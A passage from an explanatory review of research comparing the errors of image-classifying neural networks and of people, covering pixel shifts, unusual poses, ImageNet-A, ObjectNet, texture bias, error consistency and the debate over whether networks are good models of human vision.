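| AFC | 2.7% | 12.3% | 10.2% |

Shifman and Weiss's headline figure of about 40% comes from the last column. That measure is very sensitive, because a tiny change in the network's activity can switch the result from one picture of golf balls to a similar one. Labels change much less often. A random one-pixel shift, rather than the worst one, changed DINOv2's label 2.4% of the time and OpenCLIP's 5.6%.

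Huge training sets and transformers have not removed these errors. ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network trained only on ImageNet, kept its label slightly more often than DINOv2, a transformer trained on far more images. A transformer's patches also sample the image in coarse steps, and DINOv2's confidence rises and falls as the image shifts across them.

Their own remedy uses a fixed rule to score every smaller crop of the picture, then gives the unchanged network only the crop with the highest score. After a small shift, the same crop usually scores highest, so the network gets exactly the same pixels. For DINOv2, this reduced label changes under the worst one-pixel shift to about 1.3% and lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points.

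### Searching over rotations and shifts

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to roughly 10% of their width and height. They tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, and counted the network as correct on an image only if it classified every version correctly.

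| Images | Unaltered | One random change | Worst of 10 random changes | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 94.2% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 47.8% | 31.4% |

The last column is a harsh test because an error on any one version of an image counts as a failure. A person who made independent errors on one version in a thousand would fail on more than half of the images. Real errors would not be independent, but the column for one random change still allows a fairer comparison with people, who would presumably lose little accuracy from a single tilt.

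Adversarial training on pixel perturbations did not help much. The robust CIFAR-10 network scored 6.0% in the full search, and the robust MNIST network scored 1.2%, far below the standard MNIST network. Robust networks are closer to people in other experiments, but not on tilted digits. Training on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts helped more, especially when combined with a vote over several transformed copies of each test image. With both, accuracy in the full search reached 98% on MNIST, 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet.

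### Familiar objects in strange poses

Rotating an object in three dimensions can show sides of it that rotating a picture cannot. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered detailed 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic, such as a school bus and a fire truck, on a plain background. The convolutional network Inception-v3 labelled 83.2% of the common views correctly, so the artificial look of the pictures was not a serious obstacle. When the researchers chose position, distance and all three angles of rotation at random, the network labelled only 3.09% of the pictures correctly for the median object.

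That figure overstates the effect of rotation, because some of the random pictures show the object far away and therefore small. But turning an object about 8 to 10 degrees around one axis, from a pose the network had labelled correctly, was typically enough to cause an error. AlexNet also misclassified 99.9% of the poses on which Inception-v3 had been confidently wrong, and ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4%, though they usually chose a different wrong label from Inception-v3's.

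In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) showed people and five vision networks the same pictures of 51 objects, rendered upright and in unusual poses, and offered two labels for each picture. The networks included both convolutional networks and transformers. All 24 participants did the task both without a time limit and with brief exposures followed by a mask. The exposures lasted 40 milliseconds for half the participants and 150 for the other half.

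| Observer | Upright | Unusual poses |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks (average) | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

Another network, EfficientNet, had got almost half of the unusual poses wrong, which biases the test against networks. On the poses EfficientNet had got right, the five networks averaged 80.0%, still well below people with unlimited time.

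People evidently need time to recognize objects in unusual poses. They took about two seconds per picture when allowed to, and *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) cites earlier work in which recognition time grew in proportion to an object's angle from upright. A standard network uses the same amount of computation for every picture. In people, feedback connections in the visual cortex may do the extra processing, but the experiment cannot distinguish this from a simple need to gather more evidence.

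### Chat models and rotated pictures

Multimodal chat models have a different weakness, which is judging how an image is oriented. Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) asked them how far a photograph had been turned in *RotBench*. On 50 photographs, people were right 97% to 99% of the time at every angle. GPT-5 correctly identified the orientation of every upright picture and 81% of the upside-down ones, but only 41% and 59% in the two sideways positions, where guessing gives 25%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had similar trouble. In 2026, *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* reported that models asked which way the E on an eye chart faces did well when it faced right, and that their errors mostly fell on a single direction.

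A system that ignored orientation completely would name every object correctly and still fail RotBench, so these results should not be read as failures to recognise objects. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) found that models could recognise a rotated image when they were given it, but could not predict from the upright version what it would look like after a half turn.

Rotating a picture can still cause errors in a chat model's response to it. *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026) found such errors in one open model, Gemma-3, and reports that further training on rotated pictures corrected them.

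### Whether these failures are better evidence of unlike seeing

In one respect, small shifts and changes of pose allow a fairer comparison between networks and people than adversarial images do. Researchers can tailor adversarial perturbations to a network but not to a person, whereas a one-pixel shift or a randomly chosen pose is tailored to neither.

Errors after one-pixel shifts are good evidence that networks and people differ in which images they treat as the same, but we can learn little from them about which features a network uses. Choosing the crop by a fixed rule removes most of the errors without changing any weights, so the network must be using the same features as before.

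Errors on unusual poses could reveal more about whether networks see unlike humans, but the obvious alternative explanation is that networks have less experience of such poses. People have walked around buses and handled toy ones, while a network is trained only on the views photographers usually choose. Alcorn and colleagues tested part of this explanation by adding misclassified poses of their 30 objects to AlexNet's ordinary training photographs. Its error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%, but on new objects from the same classes it was still 89.2%. Training on many views of one fire truck barely helped the network recognize another. However, 30 objects are very few, and a much larger set might give a different result.

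At 40 milliseconds people were about as accurate as the five networks, but the networks tended to fail on the same pictures as each other, while people failed on different ones. All five networks called a stretcher a matchstick, apparently because of its legs, whereas most people went by the overall structure. People struggled with a jellyfish that has the outline of a lampshade, but the networks got it right. Ollikka and colleagues picked these examples by eye, and the examples suggest, but do not prove, that people rely more on structure and networks more on detail.

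Gemini 1.5 Flash did almost as well as people with unlimited time, which complicates any general conclusion about networks. Its design and training data are secret, so nobody outside Google can tell which made the difference. It also made so few errors that comparing them with people's errors can't show whether it recognises the objects the way people do.

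## Errors on ordinary photographs that are hard to classify

Networks misclassify some ordinary, unaltered photographs of common things, as well as objects in strange poses. A network could make as many errors as people do, but on entirely different photographs.

### Photographs chosen because a network failed on them

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, introduced ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs that fool networks. They built it in five steps:

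1. Choose 200 ImageNet classes that nobody should confuse, so that every error is a serious one, such as calling a Persian cat a candle.
2. Download photographs that users of sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr have labelled with those classes.
3. Run two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each photograph. Discard the photograph if they get any crop right, or if either gives the correct class more than 15% confidence.
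4. Keep at most 15 examples of any one confusion, such as Persian cat with lynx.
5. Pick out by hand the clear photographs that show only one of the classes.

For dragonflies, they downloaded 81,413 photographs. The ResNet-50 filter left 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452, and they chose 80 of those by hand.

A newly trained ResNet-50 labelled only 2.17% of ImageNet-A correctly. Ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% right on standard ImageNet photographs of the same classes. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that their own graduate students get about 90% of ImageNet-A right.

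The gap between 2% and 90% comes largely from how the photographs were selected. Step 3 removes photographs the network recognises, and step 5 removes those that people find unclear. Keeping only photographs that people got wrong and a network got right would produce the opposite gap.

The selection also affects the scores of networks that weren't used to make it. Suppose networks A and B each misclassify 10 of 100 photographs, and a researcher keeps only the 10 that A got wrong. B scores 20% on the new set if it made eight of the same errors, but 90% if it made only one, even though its accuracy on the original 100 is the same in both cases. A score on ImageNet-A therefore depends on how much a network's errors overlap with ResNet-50's, as well as on its general accuracy.

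In 2019, ResNet-152, a deeper network in the same family as ResNet-50, scored only 6.1% on ImageNet-A, so the two networks' errors overlapped heavily. A later version of the paper adds DeiT-base, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. It scored 28.2%, which means many of the photographs also fool a network without convolution. After training on 80% of ImageNet-A, ResNet-50 still scored below 2% on the rest.

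After looking through tens of thousands of candidate images, Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that networks rely too heavily on colour, texture and background. Networks associated snow with shovels, for instance, and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. Across different frames of a swimming alligator, the label changed between a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel. The conclusion is an impression from browsing, and testing it properly requires varying one property at a time.

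### Photographs taken to a plan

ObjectNet comes closer to such a test, because nobody used a network to choose its photographs. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built it by paying people to photograph household objects in their own homes. For each picture, a program randomly picked one of four rooms, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations, and a box on the phone's screen showed how to hold the object. They kept 50,000 of the 95,824 pictures, covering 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet.

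On the classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, six networks, from AlexNet to the best of 2018, scored 40 to 45 points lower than they did on ImageNet. ResNet-152 got 29% right. Seven people who labelled the objects were right about 95% of the time. This drop in the networks' scores is a better estimate than any ImageNet-A result of how much networks depend on the usual way of photographing things.

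It is less clear how much each of the three controls contributes. Barbu and colleagues report that ResNet-152's accuracy differed by about 15 points between the best and worst rooms, 15 between camera angles and 20 between rotations. But they ranked the rooms separately for each class before averaging, which turns chance differences into a gap. A class has about 160 pictures, or 40 per room. If the network gets 29% of a class right, chance alone would separate the best room from the worst by roughly 15 points.

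The dataset also has its own biases. *A reanalysis and correction to ObjectNet* (2020) points out that it contains only indoor objects that many people own and can move. But unfamiliarity with this kind of picture does not seem to be the main problem. When Barbu and colleagues retrained ResNet-152's last layer on 64 ObjectNet pictures per class, its accuracy on the shared classes reached only 50%.

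ImageNet-C takes a third approach by degrading photographs that networks normally classify well. According to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021), it applies 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts, to the ImageNet validation photographs. The object, pose and background stay the same, so any loss of accuracy must come from the corruption.

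### Accuracy since 2019

Networks have since closed most of the gap on both sets of hard photographs.

| Observer | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet (ImageNet classes) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 (2019 tests) | 6.1% | 29% |
| PEcore G (2025) | 92.6% | 88.2% |
| People (rough estimates) | 90% | 95% |

PEcore G is a vision transformer that was trained to match 5.4 billion pictures with their captions, and then trained further on video. *Perception Encoder* (2025) tested it without any training on ImageNet labels, by having it choose the class name that best fitted each picture. It had the highest scores of the models compared there, though it led by only 0.2 points on ObjectNet.

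Scores also depend on the method of testing. *DINOv3* (2025) instead trained a linear classifier on ImageNet on top of each network's features, and PEcore G scored 89.0% on ImageNet-A and 80.2% on ObjectNet. The DINOv3 network, which learned from images without labels or captions, scored 86.9% and 79.0%. It also had the lowest error score on ImageNet-C, 19.6, compared with 24.1 for its predecessor. *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (2025) found that general chat models were less accurate than specialised classifiers but held up well on corrupted images.

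These scores rule out the claim that failure on hard photographs is a lasting difference between networks and people. The failure was a property of the networks of 2019 and their training. Accuracy alone cannot show whether today's networks succeed in the way people do.

### Shape against texture

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether observers identify objects by shape or by texture, using pictures in which the two conflict. For example, they gave a cat the skin of an elephant through style transfer, a technique that redraws one picture with the surface appearance of another. They made 1,280 of these cue-conflict images from 16 categories, using only objects and textures that four convolutional networks had all classified correctly when shown separately.

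Participants saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and clicked on the category they saw. The instructions said that there was no right or wrong answer. The table counts only answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

| Observer | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
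| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

A substantial share of answers matched neither, because many of the pictures were hard for both people and networks. The contrast is still far too large for those answers to explain. It is some of the most direct evidence that standard networks and people weigh features differently, and it involves no perturbation computed to mislead a network.

Convolutional networks do not inevitably rely on texture more than shape. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and trained a ResNet-50 on the result. The network classified images by shape 81% of the time.

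Ordinary ImageNet training does little to make a network learn shape. In the same paper, a modified ResNet-50 limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to contain a whole object, had the correct label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary photographs. The figure was 10.0% when it was trained and tested on the repainted photographs.

A preference for texture does not explain most errors on hard photographs, though. Hendrycks and colleagues found that adding repainted images to ResNet-50's training raised its accuracy on ImageNet-A by only 0.13 points. Adversarial training also makes networks favour shape, but the adversarially trained network they tested scored 1.68%, slightly worse than the standard one. A network can therefore favour shape more, as people do, without getting better at photographs that people find easy.

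### Measuring shared errors

Comparing errors image by image needs a correction for accuracy. Two observers who are each right 95% of the time will agree on at least 90% of images about being right or wrong, even if they never make the same mistake. Error consistency, written κ, measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. If the observers have accuracies a and b, and their errors are unrelated, they should both be right or both be wrong on a share

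e = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

of the images. If the share actually observed is o, then

κ = (o − e) / (1 − e).

Suppose two observers each get 80 of 100 images right. Then e is 0.64 + 0.04, or 0.68, and κ depends on how many errors they share:

| Both wrong | Both right | Observed agreement o | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0.60 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 64 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 12 | 72 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 80 | 1.00 | 1 |

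The measure ignores which wrong label each observer gives, so a person who calls a cat a dog and a network that calls it a truck count as sharing an error. It also does not fully remove the influence of accuracy. If one observer is right on 80 of 100 images and the other on 95, κ can be at most 0.35, even when every error of the better observer is also an error of the worse one. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) mentions a proposal to address this by rescaling κ between its theoretical limits.

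### Whether more accurate networks err like people

For *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues collected 85,120 answers from 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes, blurred photographs and photographs with noise. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask. The researchers tested 52 networks on the same pictures.

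The best networks were more accurate than people on most of the sets, but no network's errors matched people's as closely as people's errors matched one another's. On five sets where people were more accurate than the networks (sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue conflicts and blur), more accurate networks made errors more like people's. This was not true on the other 12 sets, where networks outscored people. The limit on κ may be part of the reason, because a network that already outscores people moves further from their accuracy as it improves.

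Of two networks trained on similar amounts of data, the more accurate one made errors less like people's. Noisy Student, trained on 300 million photographs labelled by another network, was much more accurate than people overall, but its errors were not much like theirs. CLIP, a vision transformer trained on 400 million captioned pictures, had accuracy close to people's and far higher error consistency with them than Noisy Student. Geirhos and colleagues could not fully explain CLIP's result. Training a ResNet-50 on labels from CLIP did not make the ResNet-50 more robust, and CLIP's training method worked poorly with a ResNet-50.

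Networks shared many more errors with one another than with people. The table gives the error consistency between a standard ResNet-50 and three other networks.

| Compared with ResNet-50 | Sketches | Painted style | Edges | Silhouettes | Cue conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, also convolutional | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| ViT-S, a transformer | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
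| ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |

The standard ResNet-50's errors were more like those of a transformer trained on the same photographs than those of a ResNet-50 trained on repainted versions. This was true on every set, though the difference was tiny on silhouettes. The value of 0.09 for painted pictures probably exaggerates the effect, since the retrained network had been trained on that style and would be far more accurate. Even so, which errors a network makes seems to depend more on its training images than on whether it uses convolution. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on similar photographs learn the same shortcuts.

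Later work still finds a gap between the errors of networks and those of people. *LAION-C* (2025) tested networks on new distortions meant to be unfamiliar even to those trained on web-scale collections. It found error consistency with people between 0.15 and 0.45.

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed the 2021 answers for 14 kinds of distortion with 31 networks. They argued that earlier averages mixed pictures of very different difficulty, including some so degraded that people were only guessing. They measured how far each level of each distortion lowered people's accuracy, grouped the levels by difficulty, and left out levels at which people were at chance. They scored agreement by combining error consistency with how often two observers who are both wrong give the same wrong label, then divided each network's agreement with people by the agreement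 between people.

On moderately difficult pictures, convolutional networks matched people's errors better than vision transformers did, although the transformers were typically more accurate on nearly undistorted pictures. On very difficult pictures, the transformers matched people's errors better, and the convolutional networks' error consistency fell almost to zero for heavy blur and noise. Models trained on pictures with captions, such as CLIP, did well at both levels of difficulty. None of the models agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other.

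These group comparisons are weak evidence about architecture because the networks also differed in training, and the group of nine "transformers" includes EfficientNet, which is convolutional. But the reversal is a good reason to distrust any single ranking of networks by their likeness to people. Xu and colleagues suggest that moderate distortion leaves texture and shape partly intact, so an observer who relies on texture can make the same errors as one who relies on shape. If so, even a good match in errors would not prove that two observers use the same features.

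How a network learns its classes may also matter. Imagen, the generative classifier that nearly always classified images by shape, also made unusually humanlike errors. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) tested 11 networks ranging from purely discriminative to purely generative training, and reports that training between the two extremes gave the closest match to people.

Higher accuracy therefore does not reliably bring more humanlike errors, at least among the networks tested. Most networks in the 2026 study date from 2022 or earlier, so its results do not show how the errors of the 2025 record holders would compare. The record holders' scores on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet do not show this either, because the human figures for those sets are overall accuracies, and comparing errors requires knowing which photographs people get wrong.

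## Whether different errors mean different ways of seeing

Networks and people make errors on different pictures even when they are about equally accurate. The third premise of the argument is that this difference in answers reveals a difference in seeing. But an answer also depends on the observer's eyes, the time allowed and the labels available, so two observers who know the same things can answer differently.

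### Performance and competence

Firestone (2020) borrowed a distinction from linguistics in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when asked to use that knowledge. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" knows the past tense of "swim" but made a slip, whereas an English speaker who cannot follow a sentence in Mandarin does not know the language.

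Psychologists who study infants and animals design their tests around this distinction. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't understand gravity, but perhaps only because they have poor control of their hands. They stare longer at a puppet show when an object floats unsupported, which suggests that they expected it to fall. A fairer test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers taught sign language to one called Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

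Firestone wants the same care in comparisons with machines. Experimenters can give networks human limits, give people the limits of networks, or adapt the task to each. In one study, people recognised objects from small patches of a photograph until the patches shrank below a critical size, when their accuracy fell sharply. The accuracy of networks on the same patches declined gradually, and the researchers inferred that people recognise objects by a different kind of process. But they had selected the patches by testing people. On patches selected by testing networks, the networks' accuracy fell sharply too. Networks needed different patches, so they probably use different features from people, but the results were no longer evidence of a different kind of process.

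The distinction now appears in advice on testing other AI systems. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites it alongside work by Hu and Frank, who showed that a task's incidental demands can hide a model's abilities.

### Eyes, time and labels

A network receives an adversarial example as exact pixel values, while a person sees it on a screen, through an eye that blurs fine detail. Firestone points out that some perturbations never reach the eye because they are smaller than the smallest step an ordinary screen can display. If a perturbation raises a pixel value from 100 to 100.3, the screen still shows 100. A person's failure to respond to that change is not evidence about how the mind processes images.

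Firestone's main evidence is the 2018 experiment by Elsayed and colleagues, in which perturbations computed through a simulated retina affected people. The simulated retina may not be the reason they did, since it made no clear difference in later experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues. Eyesight also cannot explain why people with enough time still see a cat under a plainly visible perturbation of 32 steps. Firestone does not expect eyesight to explain every case.

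Viewing time is harder to classify. If people use a longer look for feedback processing, that processing may be part of their competence, and a brief exposure then removes some of the ability being studied. Similar answers from people and networks after a glimpse would then show only that networks resemble the early stages of human vision. But comparing networks with people who have unlimited time favors the people. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", the habit of judging animals and machines against an inflated idea of human ability.

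With a fooling image, the main limit on a network's answer is its list of labels. A person might describe AlexNet's "crossword puzzle" as black, white and grey bars above a swirling background, but AlexNet can't give that answer. A person who had to choose from its labels might be confident that "crossword puzzle" fits best without believing that the picture shows one. Firestone thinks AlexNet's confidence means roughly the same thing. The limited labels explain why a network names an object at all, but not why it ranks one label far above others that seem to people to fit equally well.

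Firestone also applies the distinction to texture. He thinks networks could have classified by shape all along, but ordinary training never required it. His own Mandarin example counts against this. A standard network could learn to rely on shape but does not yet do so, just as an English speaker could learn Mandarin but does not yet know it. Retraining on repainted photographs shows that the architecture can learn to rely on shape, but not that a standard network has already learned to.

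His example of a difference that remains under fair testing is judging whether two shapes are the same. Kim and colleagues trained nine convolutional networks on simple drawings. The networks easily learned to tell whether one shape enclosed another, but stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people need about six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. Differences in eyesight or available labels cannot explain this, because the drawings are plain and people and networks choose between the same two answers.

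Kim and colleagues attributed the networks' difficulty to a lack of feedback and similar mechanisms, but Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) argue in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that feedback might not be necessary for such visual reasoning tasks. Firestone calls an earlier version of their solution inefficient. Networks may therefore differ from humans in how easily they learn the relation rather than in whether they can learn it.

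### An attacker with a copy of one person's vision

Even if people and networks were matched on eyes, viewing time and labels, the tests would still be unequal, because researchers can use a network's gradients to search for images that fool it and cannot do this to a person. Kriegeskorte thinks that adversarial examples are probably inevitable for any system, natural or artificial, that has to generalise from limited examples to a vast range of inputs. Vision has to work under natural conditions, not against an attacker who knows every connection and can hold the image still on the retina.

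Suppose an attacker has a complete working copy of one person's visual system. The person, Anna, moves her eyes, so the attacker runs projected gradient descent on the copy while averaging over many eye positions. The search finds a change of two steps per pixel value that makes Anna see an ostrich where there is a bus and produces the same error in the copy. Everyone else still sees a bus, an outcome Kriegeskorte considers possible.

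A researcher who does not know where the copy came from then tests it as a model of human vision and finds that it calls the bus an ostrich, while a hundred volunteers do not. By the third premise, the copy sees unlike humans, even though it is an exact copy of a human visual system. So if people have adversarial examples too, a system's failure on images computed against it cannot by itself show that it sees unlike people.

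If the attacker's search failed however long it ran, the premise would be much better supported, because human vision would then have a stability that standard networks lack. Nobody knows which result to expect. One experiment found that tiny changes to an image can strongly affect a monkey's neurons, but it did not test what the monkey recognised.

Unequal access does not explain every difference, though. In Veerabadran and colleagues' experiments, even the smallest perturbations swayed a network that the researchers had not attacked far more than they swayed people, although nobody had searched the connections of either. The outside network had much in common with the attacked ones, but this supports the view that networks share sensitivities that people have only weakly. The equivalent test in the thought experiment would be to show Anna's images to other people and to networks. If the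 images misled many people and few networks, people would have shared sensitivities of their own.

Reznik and colleagues take up Kriegeskorte's point and accept that they cannot tell whether individual people have hidden weaknesses like those of the networks they attacked. But they also compared people with the 17 networks they had not attacked, and concluded that these would be "highly atypical" members of the human group. This comparison is fairer but still unequal, because the researchers had optimised the pictures to make similar networks give different answers, and had not optimised any to do the same with people.

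### Adversarial examples and visual illusions

Kriegeskorte also notes that illusions fool human vision, so an adversarial example might be a network's equivalent of an illusion. In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022), Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues reply that such errors are "nothing like the illusions experienced by humans". They give little argument for this, but an example elsewhere in their article helps with the comparison.

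In a 1963 experiment by Krauskopf, people looked at a green disc inside a red ring. When the apparatus kept the boundary between the two colours still on the retina, the boundary faded and people saw the whole target as red, although the light from the centre had not changed. One explanation is that the visual system processes edges and surfaces separately, and lets a colour spread until it meets an edge. On this account, the error comes from a rule that normally gives the right answer.

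Adversarial examples share some of these properties. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, they too exploit something that normally helps, and many of them work on more than one network. But the illusion changes the apparent colour of a disc, whereas a perturbation changes which object label the network outputs. Krauskopf also didn't need to know how any viewer's neurons were connected, and the result is evidence about human vision in general.

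The comparison with human illusions shows that bizarre errors don't rule out a sensible way of seeing. It gives no reason to think that networks see as people do, because two systems can have different illusions. Testing networks on human illusions is more informative. Firestone describes the results as mixed, with networks showing some illusions but not others. He adds that some of the failures could be due to a mismatch in the task, such as which property the network has to report.

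### Artefacts, or patterns that people miss

Most contributors to the debate over non-robust features treated them as either real patterns in the data or quirks of one network. Buckner (2020), a philosopher, adds the possibility that some are artefacts, which are systematic patterns produced by the interaction between an instrument and the world. For example, a train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes, and the drop is systematic even though the horn itself has not changed. The effect misleads anyone who does not understand it, but weather forecasters use it to measure speed.

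His mathematical example is the Gibbs phenomenon. When a sum of sine waves approximates a signal that jumps from 0 to 1, it overshoots to about 1.09 just after the jump. Adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump but never removes it. The overshoot reliably marks where the jump is but misrepresents the signal's value there. In a heartbeat recording, it could help mark the phases of each beat, but it could cause a serious error in setting a pacemaker's voltage. A non-robust feature might similarly predict labels because of the way networks transform images.

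The alternative is that networks detect real properties that people miss. Many animals have four kinds of colour-detecting cell, while most people have three, and a bird's plumage can contain vivid contrasts that other birds see but people can't. Buckner sees no reason why science should ignore such patterns. He cites the philosopher Quine, who held that evolution gave people their sense of which features are natural, and that science gradually stops relying on that sense as it matures.

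Buckner suggests distinguishing real patterns from artefacts by applying many different learning methods to the same data, since a pattern that all of them pick up is less likely to be an artefact. The evidence so far is mixed. Perturbations transfer between convolutional networks and transformers, which supports the view that the patterns are real. But Li and colleagues found that non-robust features were of little use to networks trained without labels, which suggests that some of these features are by-products of training with labels.

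The answer matters less to the third premise than to whether the network is making a mistake. Either way, networks respond to something that people use little or not at all, which is a difference in features. A bird that can tell apart two feathers that look identical to us, for example, sees differently from us but not worse.

### The case against networks as models of human vision

Bowers and colleagues put adversarial images first in their list of failures that they regard as strong evidence against networks as models of human vision, citing them as evidence of a "profound difference" between networks and people. They accept that networks predict neural activity and some human errors better than rival models do, but consider this weak evidence of likeness. They borrow an example from Guest and Martin, in which a digital clock perfectly predicts what a mechanical clock will show, although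 the two work in different ways. Benchmarks such as Brain-Score, which rates networks by how well they predict brain activity and behaviour, average over varied pictures, so a high score does not show which properties of the pictures produced the match. Bowers and colleagues want experiments that change one property at a time.

The clock example also works in reverse, because two identical clocks show different times if someone sets one an hour late. Bowers and colleagues ask for "severe" tests, which a model is likely to fail if, and only if, it is wrong in some relevant way. Images computed against the network under test may not meet that standard, since the copy of Anna's visual system could fail on such images too. Bowers and colleagues also point out that people need no adversarial training. This is good evidence that people and networks learn differently, but systems that learn differently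 can end up with similar abilities.

Other experiments in their article are harder to answer. In one series, people learned figures made of a few connected lines, which the experimenters then altered in one of two ways. The first change moved one line from above its neighbour to below it. The second moved two lines without changing any such relation. Although the second change altered more pixels, people often mistook its result for the original figure, and they rarely made that mistake after the first change. Networks made it in both cases, even after training on relations of this kind. In another study, networks recognised silhouettes better when the parts were rearranged than when the outline was jagged, while people did the opposite.

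Malhotra and colleagues tested whether different training explains why people rely on shape more than networks do. They made new objects that an observer could identify either by shape or by another cue, such as the colour of one segment. People relied on shape, while networks relied on the other cue, even when the researchers had first trained them to favour shape and then frozen 49 of a ResNet-50's 50 layers. A network that favours shape on one set of pictures therefore still has the other features and can use them again.

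None of these experiments needs gradients, so unequal access cannot explain the results. The experiments test features directly and support the third premise better than adversarial images do. However, they date from 2022 or earlier and do not cover the largest networks of 2025 and 2026.

Error Statistics' *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), a philosophy of science post, draws a similar conclusion from a case where the parts stay the same but their relation changes. The network seems to track parts that were enough for prediction during training, while people infer the relation that explains the classification. The post also quotes Bowers and colleagues complaining that peer review rewards researchers for emphasising similarities between networks and people.

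*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article by Bowers and colleagues with commentaries and a reply in 2023. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) defended networks as a general framework for psychology, arguing that researchers can extend these models and use them to study human cognition as a whole without losing sight of individual findings. Many commentators agreed that current networks explain few psychological results, but expected improvement from more realistic training images, input from two eyes, or tasks other than labelling. Several thought that Bowers and colleagues wanted to abandon networks. Bowers and colleagues denied this in their reply, and pointed out that they had recommended modified networks among other approaches.

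The two sides still disagree about whether a model of vision must be able to recognise photographs. Several commentators treat this as a minimum requirement. Bowers and colleagues reject it because an older model that handles only line drawings accounts for people's sensitivity to the relations between parts, while current networks do not. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) treat model quality as having several dimensions, and ask researchers to be clear about what they want a model for. On that view, an adversarial example can count against a network as a model of human behaviour without making it any worse at predicting neural activity.
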